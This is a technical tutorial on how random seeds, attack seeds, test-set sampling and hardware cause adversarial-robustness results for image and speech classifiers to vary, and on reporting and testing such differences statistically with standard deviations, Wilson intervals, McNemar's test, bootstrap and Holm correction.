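A final test measures one trained classifier. If the developer trains again with the same code, data and settings but a different seed, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate will all change, usually by a little and sometimes by a lot. A one-point gain from a new method is weak evidence that the method is better until the developer knows how much the results vary between seeds.

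### Four sources of variation

Repeated evaluations differ for four main reasons. An evaluator can measure each one by varying it and holding the others fixed:

| Source | What varies | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Initial weights, order of the examples, random crops and flips, random starts of the training attacks | Train several classifiers and test them on the same examples, with the same attack seed and hardware |
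| Attack seed | Random starts of PGD, random changes tried by Square Attack | Save one classifier and rerun the attack on the same examples |
| Test examples | Which examples happen to be in the test set | Save one classifier and score it on separate groups of examples |
| Hardware and software | Rounding errors, speed | Repeat the run with the same seeds on another machine |

Splitting the training seed further, into one seed for initial weights and one for data order, is rarely worth the effort. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to separate the two. Two found that initial weights matter more, and a third found that data order does. A fourth changed a single bit of the initial weights, and the resulting networks differed as much as networks trained with different seeds. Jordan reproduced this result, but it depended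 on the length of training.

If a one-bit difference is enough to change a run's result, a rounding difference between two processors may be too, so using the same seed on another machine can amount to using a new seed. Changes to the code can have the same effect. Pan found that adding extra measurements to a training run changed which seeds collapsed. A seed number therefore identifies a run only if the exact code and hardware are also specified.

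Hardware also matters during evaluation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a 2025 competition for programs that prove robustness, in which the same proof attempt gave different results on different hardware because of rounding. A time limit can add to these differences, since a faster machine gets more done within the limit.

To isolate the effect of the attack seed, an evaluator can repeat the attack on the same trained classifier. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) evaluated already trained classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, three times each, so the training seed could not affect the differences. But one of their defences adds random noise to every input, so its repeats vary in both the attack and the noise. An evaluator can separate the two effects by storing the attacked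 images and classifying them again with fresh noise.

Rerunning an attack with different seeds shows how much robust accuracy varies and gives a better estimate of it. Suppose five runs on the same 1,000 examples each leave between 600 and 604 classified correctly, but only 595 are classified correctly in all five. The attack seed then changes robust accuracy by up to 0.4 percentage points. The robust accuracy to report is 59.5%, because the classifier got each of the other 405 examples wrong either before the attack or in at least one run.

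Rerunning the training does not show how much the choice of test examples matters, because every run shares the same test set. At 50% robust accuracy, a new test set of 10,000 examples would typically shift the result by about 0.5 points, and one of 1,000 examples by about 1.6.

### Ordinary spreads between training seeds

For standard adversarial training, the three numbers vary little. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 five times and tested each network with PGD-100. The last column follows from the other two:

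| Run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.52% | 52.80% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 82.41% | 52.28% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 82.39% | 52.74% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 82.30% | 52.55% | 36.1% |
| 5 | 82.31% | 52.63% | 36.1% |

The reported standard deviations are 0.08 points for clean accuracy and 0.18 for robust accuracy. They were calculated by dividing the sum of the squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than the number of runs, which is usual when using a few runs to estimate the spread of all possible ones, gives 0.09 and 0.20. With three runs the two versions differ by 22%, so a report should specify which it uses.

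Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods with seeds 0, 1 and 2, using the same network design and training schedule for all of them. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, as mean ± standard deviation:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 ± 0.14% | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 ± 0.32% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| FGSM-CUAP (starts from changes that fool many images) | 80.76 ± 2.10% | 49.55 ± 0.22% |
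| FGSM | 69.17 ± 0.95% | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| FGSM-RS (random start) | 77.66 ± 4.65% | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| ELLE (penalizes a curved loss) | 77.78 ± 8.82% | 32.46 ± 25.27% |

The gap between the best and worst of three runs is always 1.73 to 2 times the standard deviation. That gap is about 0.15 points for PGD training and about 9 to 11 points for FGSM-RS. At least one FGSM-RS seed must have scored at least 46%, which is above the PGD average, and at least one must have scored 40% or less, so someone who trained each method once could have ranked either one higher.

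Clean accuracy can vary more between seeds than robust accuracy, and attack success rate then varies with it. For FGSM-CUAP, suppose robust accuracy stays at 49.55% while clean accuracy rises from one standard deviation below its mean (78.66%) to one above (82.86%). The attack success rate rises from 37.0% to 40.2%, even though the classifier gets just as many attacked images right. The evaluator should therefore calculate the attack success rate separately for each run and report the spread of those rates.

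A small spread may also mean that every run fails in the same way. Plain FGSM training has a spread of only 0.30 points, but when Pan repeated it with three seeds under the benchmark's settings, it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 every time. The benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation result, which can produce a usable network even when a run collapses. In the benchmark's released CIFAR-10 curves, Pan found 11 runs whose current weights collapsed, and in seven of them the averaged weights never did. So the same seeds can look stable or unstable depending on which weights the evaluator tests.

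Stability on one dataset does not carry over to another. NuAT, a method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images, had a spread of 0.18 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its spread was 3.29 points for robust accuracy and 14.39 for clean accuracy. ELLE's spread was 25.27 points on CIFAR-10 but 0.21 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

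### When the mean describes no run

A standard deviation of 25 points usually means that the runs had two different outcomes. Pan's own training method shows this clearly when it runs without its guard, the rule that resets the weights after a drop in validation robustness:

| Seed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.84% | about 50.7% | about 36% |
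| 3 | 79.28% | about 50.7% | about 36% |
| 1 | 92.58% | 7.57% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 92.37% | 7.48% | 91.9% |
| Mean | 86.0% | 29.1% | 64% |

Two of the four networks are as robust as the best fast methods, and the other two have collapsed. The mean robust accuracy of 29.1% is more than 20 points away from every run, so a developer who trains once should not expect a result near it. Averaging the four attack success rates gives 64%, but calculating the rate from the mean clean accuracy and mean robust accuracy gives 66%. A report on such a method should give the number of collapsed runs and, separately, the results of the other runs.

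The published averages for ELLE suggest the same pattern. If two seeds gave equal results and the third stood apart, the mean and standard deviation determine both values, apart from the direction of the outlier. Taking the third seed as the lower one gives:

| Attack | Published result | Two matching seeds | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
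| CR, another strong attack | 39.77 ± 12.77% | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 47.1% | 3.3% |

This is a reconstruction, but the results fit together well. It puts the two matching seeds at 47.1% under both strong attacks. The alternative, a single high seed, is implausible because that seed would need 61.6% under AutoAttack, more than any ELLE seed can have scored under PGD-10. The third network therefore seems to have almost no robustness, although it still scores about 47% under PGD-10. An evaluator who compared seeds with PGD-10 alone would have seen a spread of 3.5 points and probably missed the collapse.

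Good results from three seeds are weak evidence that a fourth will be good too, and their standard deviation doesn't measure how often runs fail. Pan also tried pulling the weights continuously towards their average, and the five results under AutoAttack were 50.45%, 50.29%, 50.39%, 7.14% and 50.11%. If Pan had stopped after the first three, the result would have been 50.38 ± 0.08%, with the same spread as PGD training in the benchmark.

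### Estimating how often training collapses

Pan's four guarded runs all survived, but this does not rule out a high collapse rate. If each run collapses with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* runs survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with no collapses, Pan sets this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^4=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 53\%$$

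This is a one-sided bound at 95% confidence. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 runs without a collapse, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. One guarded run takes about 1.05 hours, so 59 would take around 62 hours. Doing that many runs is practical for a CIFAR-10 network but rarely for a large model.

Two of the four unguarded runs collapsed and none of the four guarded runs did, but this is also weak evidence for the guard. A method that collapses in half its runs has a 6% chance of completing four runs without a collapse. The comparison is even weaker because the guard reset the weights only in the run with seed 2. The guarded run with seed 1 finished with 50.40% robust accuracy without any resets, while the unguarded run with that seed collapsed to 7.57%. Something else must have caused the difference, perhaps a small change in the code that altered the random numbers. The seed 2 run is better evidence,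 because its robust accuracy fell and then recovered after the resets.

The developer should also define a collapse before looking at the results. Pan counts a collapse when validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%. This definition works well for finding the moment of collapse in a training log, but it misses the unguarded run with seed 1, whose final validation accuracy under PGD-10 was still 59.2%. To estimate a failure rate, it is safer to count every final network that scores below a set level under a strong attack, whatever its training curve looked like.

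### How much of the spread comes from the test set

Two equally good networks can get different scores on the same test set. Each is right about some borderline images that the other gets wrong, and these differences don't quite cancel out on a limited number of images, though they would on an unlimited supply of new ones. Scores can therefore differ between seeds even if no seed produces a better network than any other.

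Jordan found that nearly all the variation in clean accuracy between seeds comes from which images happen to be in the test set. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each, and got an average accuracy of 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But when Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Picking the seed with the highest test score would therefore have hardly improved the network.

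The variance between runs on unlimited test data can be estimated by subtracting the part that independent errors would produce:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(e_S)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(e_i)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of test examples, and *e*ₛ is a run's error rate on the test set. The value *eᵢ* is 1 if the run's model misclassifies example *i* and 0 otherwise, and the variances are taken over runs. Independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. With an unlimited test set, the estimated standard deviation would be 0.033 points.

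Jordan's experiments measured accuracy on unattacked inputs, so the finding may not hold for robust accuracy. The formula still applies if *eᵢ* is 1 whenever the network gets example *i* wrong before or under attack. With only a few runs, there is a simpler check. If a share *p* of runs gets an example right, the variance for that example is *p*(1 − *p*), and two runs disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Independent errors would therefore produce a standard deviation of

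$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}$$

where *D* is the average share of test examples on which two runs disagree, one being right and the other wrong.

For the five PGD-trained networks above, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.20 points on 10,000 images. Independent errors would produce this standard deviation if two networks had different outcomes on about 8% of the images. If the outcomes differed on only 2%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and about three quarters of the variance would come from real differences between the networks. The published accuracies do not show how often the outcomes differed, but anyone who has saved the outcome for each image can calculate this in seconds.

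Collapsed runs clearly fall outside Jordan's result. The robust accuracies of one of Pan's surviving networks and one of the collapsed ones differ by 43 points, so the two must disagree on at least 43% of the test images. If errors were independent, that much disagreement would give a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, but the actual standard deviation is 25 points.

Jordan found similar exceptions without any attack. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each, the smaller had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.80 points on the test set but only about 0.21 on unlimited test data. For the larger, which is known to train unstably, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its seeds really were better. The same was true of the CIFAR-10 networks after only 4 epochs of training, when the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 on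 unlimited test data.

Real differences between seeds were also larger when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited data was 0.034 points for similar photographs and 0.257 points for sketches. Similarly, robust accuracy might vary little between seeds under the attack used in training but much more under another attack, so the spread is worth measuring separately for each one.

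### Ten networks with the same accuracy but different certificates

Le and Cao report a much larger spread. They trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and measured certified robustness, the share of inputs that a program called a verifier could certify. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with only 0.057 points for clean accuracy.

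Le and Cao conclude from this and a second dataset that recent progress in certified robustness is probably unconvincing. They list eleven papers that report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and point out that these gains are smaller than the spread between seeds.

The ten networks really did differ, and the spread is not an accident of the small test set. Le and Cao checked only the first 100 test images, but independent errors on 100 images can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. They also repeated Jordan's split, with 50 images in each half. The correlation between the halves was 98.6% at ε = 0.007, so a network that did well on one half almost always did well on the other.

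How large the difference looks depends heavily on the choice of ε:

| ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The average falls by 59 points as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If each network has a similar curve but starts to fail at a slightly different ε, a shift of about 0.001 is enough to produce the whole 28.9 points. The networks would then differ by roughly 14% in the size of change they can provably withstand, which is a real difference but a much less dramatic one. The spread would be close to zero at a much smaller ε, where the verifier would succeed for nearly every image on every network, and at a much larger ε, where it would succeed for almost none.

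The result is also limited because Le and Cao did not use adversarial training. They altered the training images only by random rotations of up to 10 degrees, so the training did not push the networks towards a particular level of robustness against attacks. An ε of 0.007 is about a fortieth of the 0.3 at which researchers usually test robust MNIST classifiers. The eleven papers propose methods for improving certified robustness, often by training for it, and the spread between seeds could be far smaller for those methods, as it is for robust accuracy under PGD training. Measuring the spread would require retraining networks with those methods, using several seeds.

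Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. This makes the clean accuracies almost equal, so the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 points is partly due to the stopping rule. Some networks may also have trained longer than others before reaching the threshold, which could affect their robustness. Training every network for the same number of epochs would remove that difference.

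The verifier also adds some variation. It had five minutes for each image, and an image it couldn't prove robust in that time was not counted as certified, even if no attack on it could succeed. Some networks may be harder to verify than others. Running a strong attack on the same images would show how many of the failed proofs correspond to real errors.

Le and Cao also warn against choosing the seed with the highest certified robustness, since its advantage may not carry over to new data. On MNIST, the correlations between the two halves were all above 96%, which suggests that it would. The warning fits their second dataset better, where networks detect frost in images of Mars. There the correlation was as low as 31%, and at five of the six values of ε the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not far above what independent errors on 100 images could produce. A developer can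 choose a seed on validation images and then verify the chosen network on new ones to see whether the advantage lasts.

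## Showing the variation and testing a difference

A developer who has trained several networks with different seeds has to summarize their results in a few numbers and decide whether a gap between two methods is larger than chance would produce. Results vary for several reasons at once, and a "±" after a mean can stand for quite different quantities.

### What "±" can mean

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, list five training runs of their method, which make a good worked example. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has ten times as many training images as the rarest. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The attack success rates below follow from the two accuracies:

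| Run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.13% | 22.42% | 51.40% |
| 2 | 46.57% | 22.23% | 52.27% |
| 3 | 46.47% | 22.27% | 52.08% |
| 4 | 46.59% | 22.12% | 52.52% |
| 5 | 46.01% | 22.52% | 51.05% |
| Mean | 46.35% | 22.31% | 51.86% |

There are four common ways to describe the spread of the robust accuracies:

- The standard deviation is 0.16 points. It describes how far a single run typically is from the mean, so it tells a developer what to expect from training once.
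- The standard error is 0.07 points, which is the standard deviation divided by √5. It describes how far the mean of five runs typically is from the mean of a very large number of runs.
- The 95% confidence interval runs from 22.12% to 22.51%. If developers repeated the five-run experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the long-run mean, provided the runs vary roughly normally.
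- The range runs from 22.12% to 22.52%, the lowest and highest results.

For *n* runs with results *z*₁ to *zₙ* and mean *z̄*, the standard deviation *s* and the confidence interval are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n}(z_r-\bar z)^2},\qquad \bar z\pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier *t* allows for *s* being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five, and close to 1.96 for very many. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* uses these formulas for its classifiers. It first averages each seed's results over its three groups of test tasks, so *n* remains the number of seeds.

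A developer could therefore write the same five results as 22.31 ± 0.16, 22.31 ± 0.07 or 22.31 ± 0.20, and all three would be correct. The label should name the measure, what varied and how many runs there were, as in "mean ± standard deviation over five training seeds". A conference checklist attached to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes an instruction to state which source of variation the error bars capture. The paper answers "No" to the checklist question on whether it reports suitable error bars.

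### How little three seeds establish

As a developer adds seeds, the standard deviation stabilizes and the confidence interval narrows, but the range stays the same or grows. The table shows what to expect if results are normally distributed. Its second and third columns are in units of the standard deviation between seeds.

| Seeds | Average range | 95% margin of the mean | True standard deviation, relative to the estimate (95% interval) |
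|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | ±2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 times |
| 5 | 2.3 | ±1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 3.1 | ±0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 30 | 4.1 | ±0.4 | 0.8 to 1.3 times |

The range of results tends to widen as more seeds are run, so ranges are comparable only when the number of seeds is the same. Le and Cao cite an experiment in which the accuracies of 50 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 points, or five standard deviations. The range across Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs was more than nine standard deviations. A method tested with ten seeds will therefore usually have a wider range than an equally stable method tested with three.

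A fourth seed has a 50% chance of giving a result outside the range of the first three, whatever the shape of the distribution. The standard deviation estimated from three seeds is also very uncertain, since the true value could be half the estimate or six times the estimate.

Three seeds are weak evidence for comparing methods too. If two methods are equally good, one of them will beat the other on all three seeds a quarter of the time. The chance of a clean sweep falls to 6.3% with five seeds and 3.1% with six, so a developer who only counts wins needs at least six seeds to get below the usual 5% threshold. The size of the differences adds information, but only if the developer assumes something about their distribution.

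### Uncertainty from the test set

For one fixed network with robust accuracy *R* on *n* examples, the choice of test examples contributes a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. At *R* = 50%, the margin is about 1 point with 10,000 examples and 3 points with 1,000. The formula assumes that examples are independent draws, so near-duplicates in the test set make the true margin wider. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the formula agreed reasonably well with the variation measured by resampling the data on three classification tasks.

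The 22.3% result for Cho and colleagues' networks, measured on 10,000 test images, has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. This is more than twice the standard deviation between their seeds, so a new test set would probably change the result more than a new seed would.

For attack success rate, *n* is the number of initially correct examples, which may be much smaller than the test set. Suppose a classifier gets 300 of 400 examples right and the attack breaks 15 of those, for a rate of 5%. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.5 points. But it works badly for rates near 0% or 100%, and if the attack had broken nothing, it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, it is

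$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval is about 3% to 8% for 15 breaks in 300 examples, and 0% to 1.3% for no breaks in 300. These intervals account only for the choice of examples, not for an attack that was too weak to find the errors, which is often the bigger problem.

### Calculating attack success rate run by run

In the five runs of Cho and colleagues, robust accuracy tends to be lower when clean accuracy is higher (correlation about −0.97). Five runs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely (the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to almost −1), but its direction is clear enough, and this relationship affects attack success rate.

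Since the rate is 1 − *R*/*C*, a high *C* and a low *R* both raise it, and in these runs they occur together. Its standard deviation over the five runs is 0.61 points. A reader who had only the published means and standard deviations, and treated the two accuracies as independent, would get 0.44. The general approximation is

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{ASR}}^2\approx\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{R\,\sigma_C}{C^2}\right)^2-2\rho\,\frac{\sigma_R}{C}\cdot\frac{R\,\sigma_C}{C^2}$$

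where *σ_C* and *σ_R* are the standard deviations of the two accuracies and *ρ* is their correlation. With the same means and standard deviations, the result could be anywhere from 0.06 points (*ρ* = 1) to 0.62 points (*ρ* = −1). Summaries of clean and robust accuracy therefore cannot replace the attack success rates of the individual runs.

The choice of checkpoint may explain the correlation. Cho and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-20. In their main results, clean accuracy rises from 46.13% at the best checkpoint to 47.22% at the last, while robust accuracy falls from 22.42% to 21.82%. Robust accuracy therefore drops 0.55 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. The slope across the five runs is almost the same, at 0.58, so the runs may differ mainly in how late in training their best checkpoint came. The epoch numbers of the five checkpoints would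 show whether this is the case.

### Comparing two results on the same examples

When two classifiers or two attacks use the same test examples, the evaluator can compare the outcomes example by example. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, do this for attacks on deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is real or AI-generated. In ARMOR++, language models direct a set of five image attacks. The attacks are developed on other detectors, without any queries to the target. Against one target, ARMOR++ succeeded on 316 of 713 fake images, and its predecessor ARMOR on 282:

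| | ARMOR succeeded | ARMOR failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR++ succeeded | 242 | 74 | 316 |
| ARMOR++ failed | 40 | 357 | 397 |
| Total | 282 | 431 | 713 |

Both attacks had the same outcome on 599 images, so those images don't help show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 114, which split 74 to 40. If the attacks were equally good, each of these would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value, 0.0019, is the probability that 114 such tosses would split at least this unevenly.

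With *b* and *c* for the two unequal outcomes, the difference between the rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The success rates of ARMOR and ARMOR++ differ by 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 7.7. If the two attacks had been tested on separate sets of 713 images with the same success rates, the interval would run from −0.3 to 9.9 and include zero. Using the same images for both narrows the interval because some images are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both. Because of this pairing, overlapping intervals for the two separate rates do not rule out a real difference.

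McNemar's test can compare the robust accuracies of two classifiers in the same way. It cannot directly compare their attack success rates, which have different denominators. To compare those rates, the evaluator can apply the test to only the examples that both classifiers initially get right, or use the bootstrap described below for the full rates.

The test's conclusion applies only to the two networks tested. That is enough for someone choosing between two downloaded classifiers. A developer who wants to know which training method is better also needs several networks trained with each method.

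### Why three seeds are not three times the data

Korgialas and colleagues ran every attack with three seeds, which gives 3 × 713 = 2,139 outcomes. Treating these as independent trials would reduce the margin of error for ARMOR++ from about 3.6 points to 2.1, but the three outcomes for one image are closely related. If all the seeds agreed on every image, the second and third seeds would add no information, yet the interval would still shrink by 42%.

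They avoid this by taking a majority vote of the three seeds for each image and calculating a Wilson interval of 40.7% to 48.0% from the 713 results. They report the variation between seeds separately, as a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. They also give the counts behind each McNemar test and say which comparisons they did not test. On a second set of 693 higher-quality images, ARMOR++ led ARMOR by 3.8 points, which they describe as a consistent ordering, not a significant gain.

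Most of this is worth copying, with two changes for an evaluation of adversarial training. First, the evaluator should compute attack success rate only over images the detector got right before any attack. The paper divides by all 713 images, including about ten that the detector had already got wrong. Second, the evaluator should replace the majority vote over seeds. The paper's seeds vary the attack, so the vote describes a typical outcome for an attacker with one try. To estimate robust accuracy, an attack should count as successful on an image if it succeeds with any seed. If the seeds vary the training instead, a majority vote would describe an ensemble of three networks that nobody plans to use, so the evaluator should score each network and average the scores.

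Pooling is even more misleading when it hides differences between networks. Suppose three training seeds give robust accuracies of 45%, 50% and 55%, each measured on 10,000 images. Pooling the 30,000 outcomes gives a mean of 50% with a margin of 0.6 points. Calculating the margin from the three seed accuracies instead gives 12 points, which better reflects the uncertainty in the method's average.

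Repeated runs also share choices that no number of seeds can average out. Bouthillier and colleagues write the variance of the mean of *k* runs as

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where *V* is the variance of one run and *ρ* is the correlation between runs that have the same tuned settings, for example, or the same split of the data. With *ρ* = 0.5, ten runs are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only 2.

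They tested this on five tasks, none of which involved adversarial training. When they varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were never worth more than about two fully independent ones, each with its own search for good settings. Varying everything except that search raised the figure to between 2 and 100, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for 100 fully independent ones. A developer should therefore let the seed control as much as possible, including the data order, the random crops and the training-validation split.

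### Comparing two training methods

The simplest fair way to compare two methods is to train both with the same list of seeds and subtract the results seed by seed. The *t* formula then gives a confidence interval for the mean difference. The full list of differences should appear too, because one seed can be misleading.

Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, show how misleading a single seed can be. They trained detectors of fake speech with ordinary cross-entropy and with seven alternatives, using three seeds each. At seed 1, one alternative had an error rate of 0.307, 12% lower than cross-entropy's 0.349. At seed 2, its error rate was 0.575, the worst of all 24 runs. Its extra loss term had such a small weight that the method was almost identical to cross-entropy, so most of this difference was probably chance.

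The three cross-entropy runs had a standard deviation of only 0.002, which on its own would suggest that the training was very stable. Lysikova and colleagues attribute this agreement to chance, which is plausible given how much the results of the near-identical method varied.

Matching seeds often reduces the noise, but not always. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) compared versions of an image classifier that examines a picture in several steps. With three matched seeds, one version led another by 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.29 points, compared with 0.40 if the seeds had been unrelated. In another comparison from the same experiment, matching raised the standard deviation from 0.53 to 0.71. With only three seeds, both changes may be due to chance. If 0.29 is about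 right, narrowing the 95% interval to ±0.1 points would take roughly 35 seeds.

Cho and colleagues repeated only their own method, running it five times. They conclude from the small spread that their improvements are not due to random variation, but that conclusion also depends on how much the other methods vary. The most robust alternative, AWP, had 21.85% robust accuracy in its single run, 0.46 points below the new method's mean. If AWP varies as much between seeds as the new method does, this gap is 2.7 times its standard error, just short of the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level. The gain in clean accuracy is far more secure, at 46.35% against 40.46%. Under AutoAttack the lead in robust accuracy was only 0.15 points, and the five-run results do not include that attack.

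A seed-matched interval describes how the methods compare on one particular test set. To allow for the choice of examples as well, the developer can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds, introduced a version that covers both sources. For two adversarially trained classifiers, it works as follows:

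1. Save a table for each method with one row per seed and one column per test example, recording whether the example was wrong from the start, broken or surviving.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are in the table, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both methods.
3. Draw test examples with replacement in the same way.
4. Recalculate clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate for every drawn seed, average them, and record the differences between the methods.
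5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

This resampling requires no new training or attacks, but it works poorly with three seeds. One draw in nine picks the same seed three times, and the resampled spread between seeds is too small on average. With so few seeds, it is better to report the seed interval and the test-set interval side by side.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a different criterion, the probability that one run of method A beats one run of method B. They recommend calling A better only if the confidence interval for this probability is entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. Detecting a probability of 75% reliably takes about 29 runs of each method. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. Comparing single runs also gave a false positive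 in about 10% of cases where there was no improvement.

The criterion does not measure the size of the gain. For normally distributed results, a probability of 75% corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation. With ordinary PGD training, that is around 0.2 points, which few users would notice. The report should therefore also give the difference in points.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that networks which differ only in their seed are a small and biased sample of those a method can produce, since the developer could also have chosen other settings. To compare the best possible models, it recommends tuning the seed like any other setting. Jordan's results suggest that this helps little unless training collapses on some seeds. Giving both methods the same tuning budget is usually more important.

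### Correcting for many comparisons

A developer who compares seven versions of a method with a baseline on all three metrics runs 21 tests. If no version differs from the baseline and the tests are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one p-value is below 0.05. These tests are not independent, because they share a baseline and attack success rate can be calculated from the two accuracies, but the chance is still much higher than 5%.

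The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. Holm's method controls the same risk and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

Li and colleagues used Holm's method on two comparisons over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their full system scored 0.21 points lower than a simpler version, with an uncorrected interval from −0.40 to −0.02 and a p-value of 0.032. Holm's method doubles the p-value to 0.064, above the usual threshold of 0.05. P-values just below and just above 0.05 are about equally strong evidence, so publishing the interval and both p-values is more useful than calling the result significant or not. Korgialas and colleagues' comparison with ARMOR had the largest of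 12 p-values, so Holm's method leaves it at 0.0019, while Bonferroni would raise it to 0.023.

The best way to limit the problem of multiple comparisons is to name one main comparison before seeing the results, such as robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the chosen checkpoint, and to treat the others as exploratory. Statistical corrections are of little use on a large leaderboard such as RobustBench, whose 99 CIFAR-10 entries form 4,851 pairs. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the winner of such a contest is always somewhat arbitrary, and recommend highlighting every method that cannot be reliably distinguished from the best.

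### Drawing the results

The most useful single figure has clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical, with one point per seed and one colour per method. Since *R* = (1 − ASR) × *C*, points on the same straight line through the origin have equal attack success rates. The figure therefore shows all three numbers and how they vary together. The five runs of Cho and colleagues would form a narrow band sloping downwards, which a single point with two error bars would hide.

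A plot of results over rounds of retraining should show each seed as a thin line, with the median as a thicker line on top. Howe and colleagues use a median with a shaded band from the lowest to the highest seed, which is easier to read when there are many models. But a band doesn't show whether the same seed was worst in every round. The median can also come from different seeds in different rounds, so its line may not match the results of any one classifier. The caption should give the number of seeds, and the figure should mark any round where that number changes.

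An ordinary axis from 0% to 100% hides important differences near its ends. A fall in attack success rate from 2% to 0.2% makes the attacker's job ten times harder but is barely visible. Howe and colleagues plot some of their success rates on a log-odds axis, where the position of a rate *p* is

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this axis, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% are at about −2, −0.95, 0, 0.95 and 2, but the labels should still show percentages. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no position on the axis. For 0%, the evaluator can draw an arrow from the upper end of the Wilson interval, which is 1.3% for no breaks in 300, and for 100%, from the lower end.

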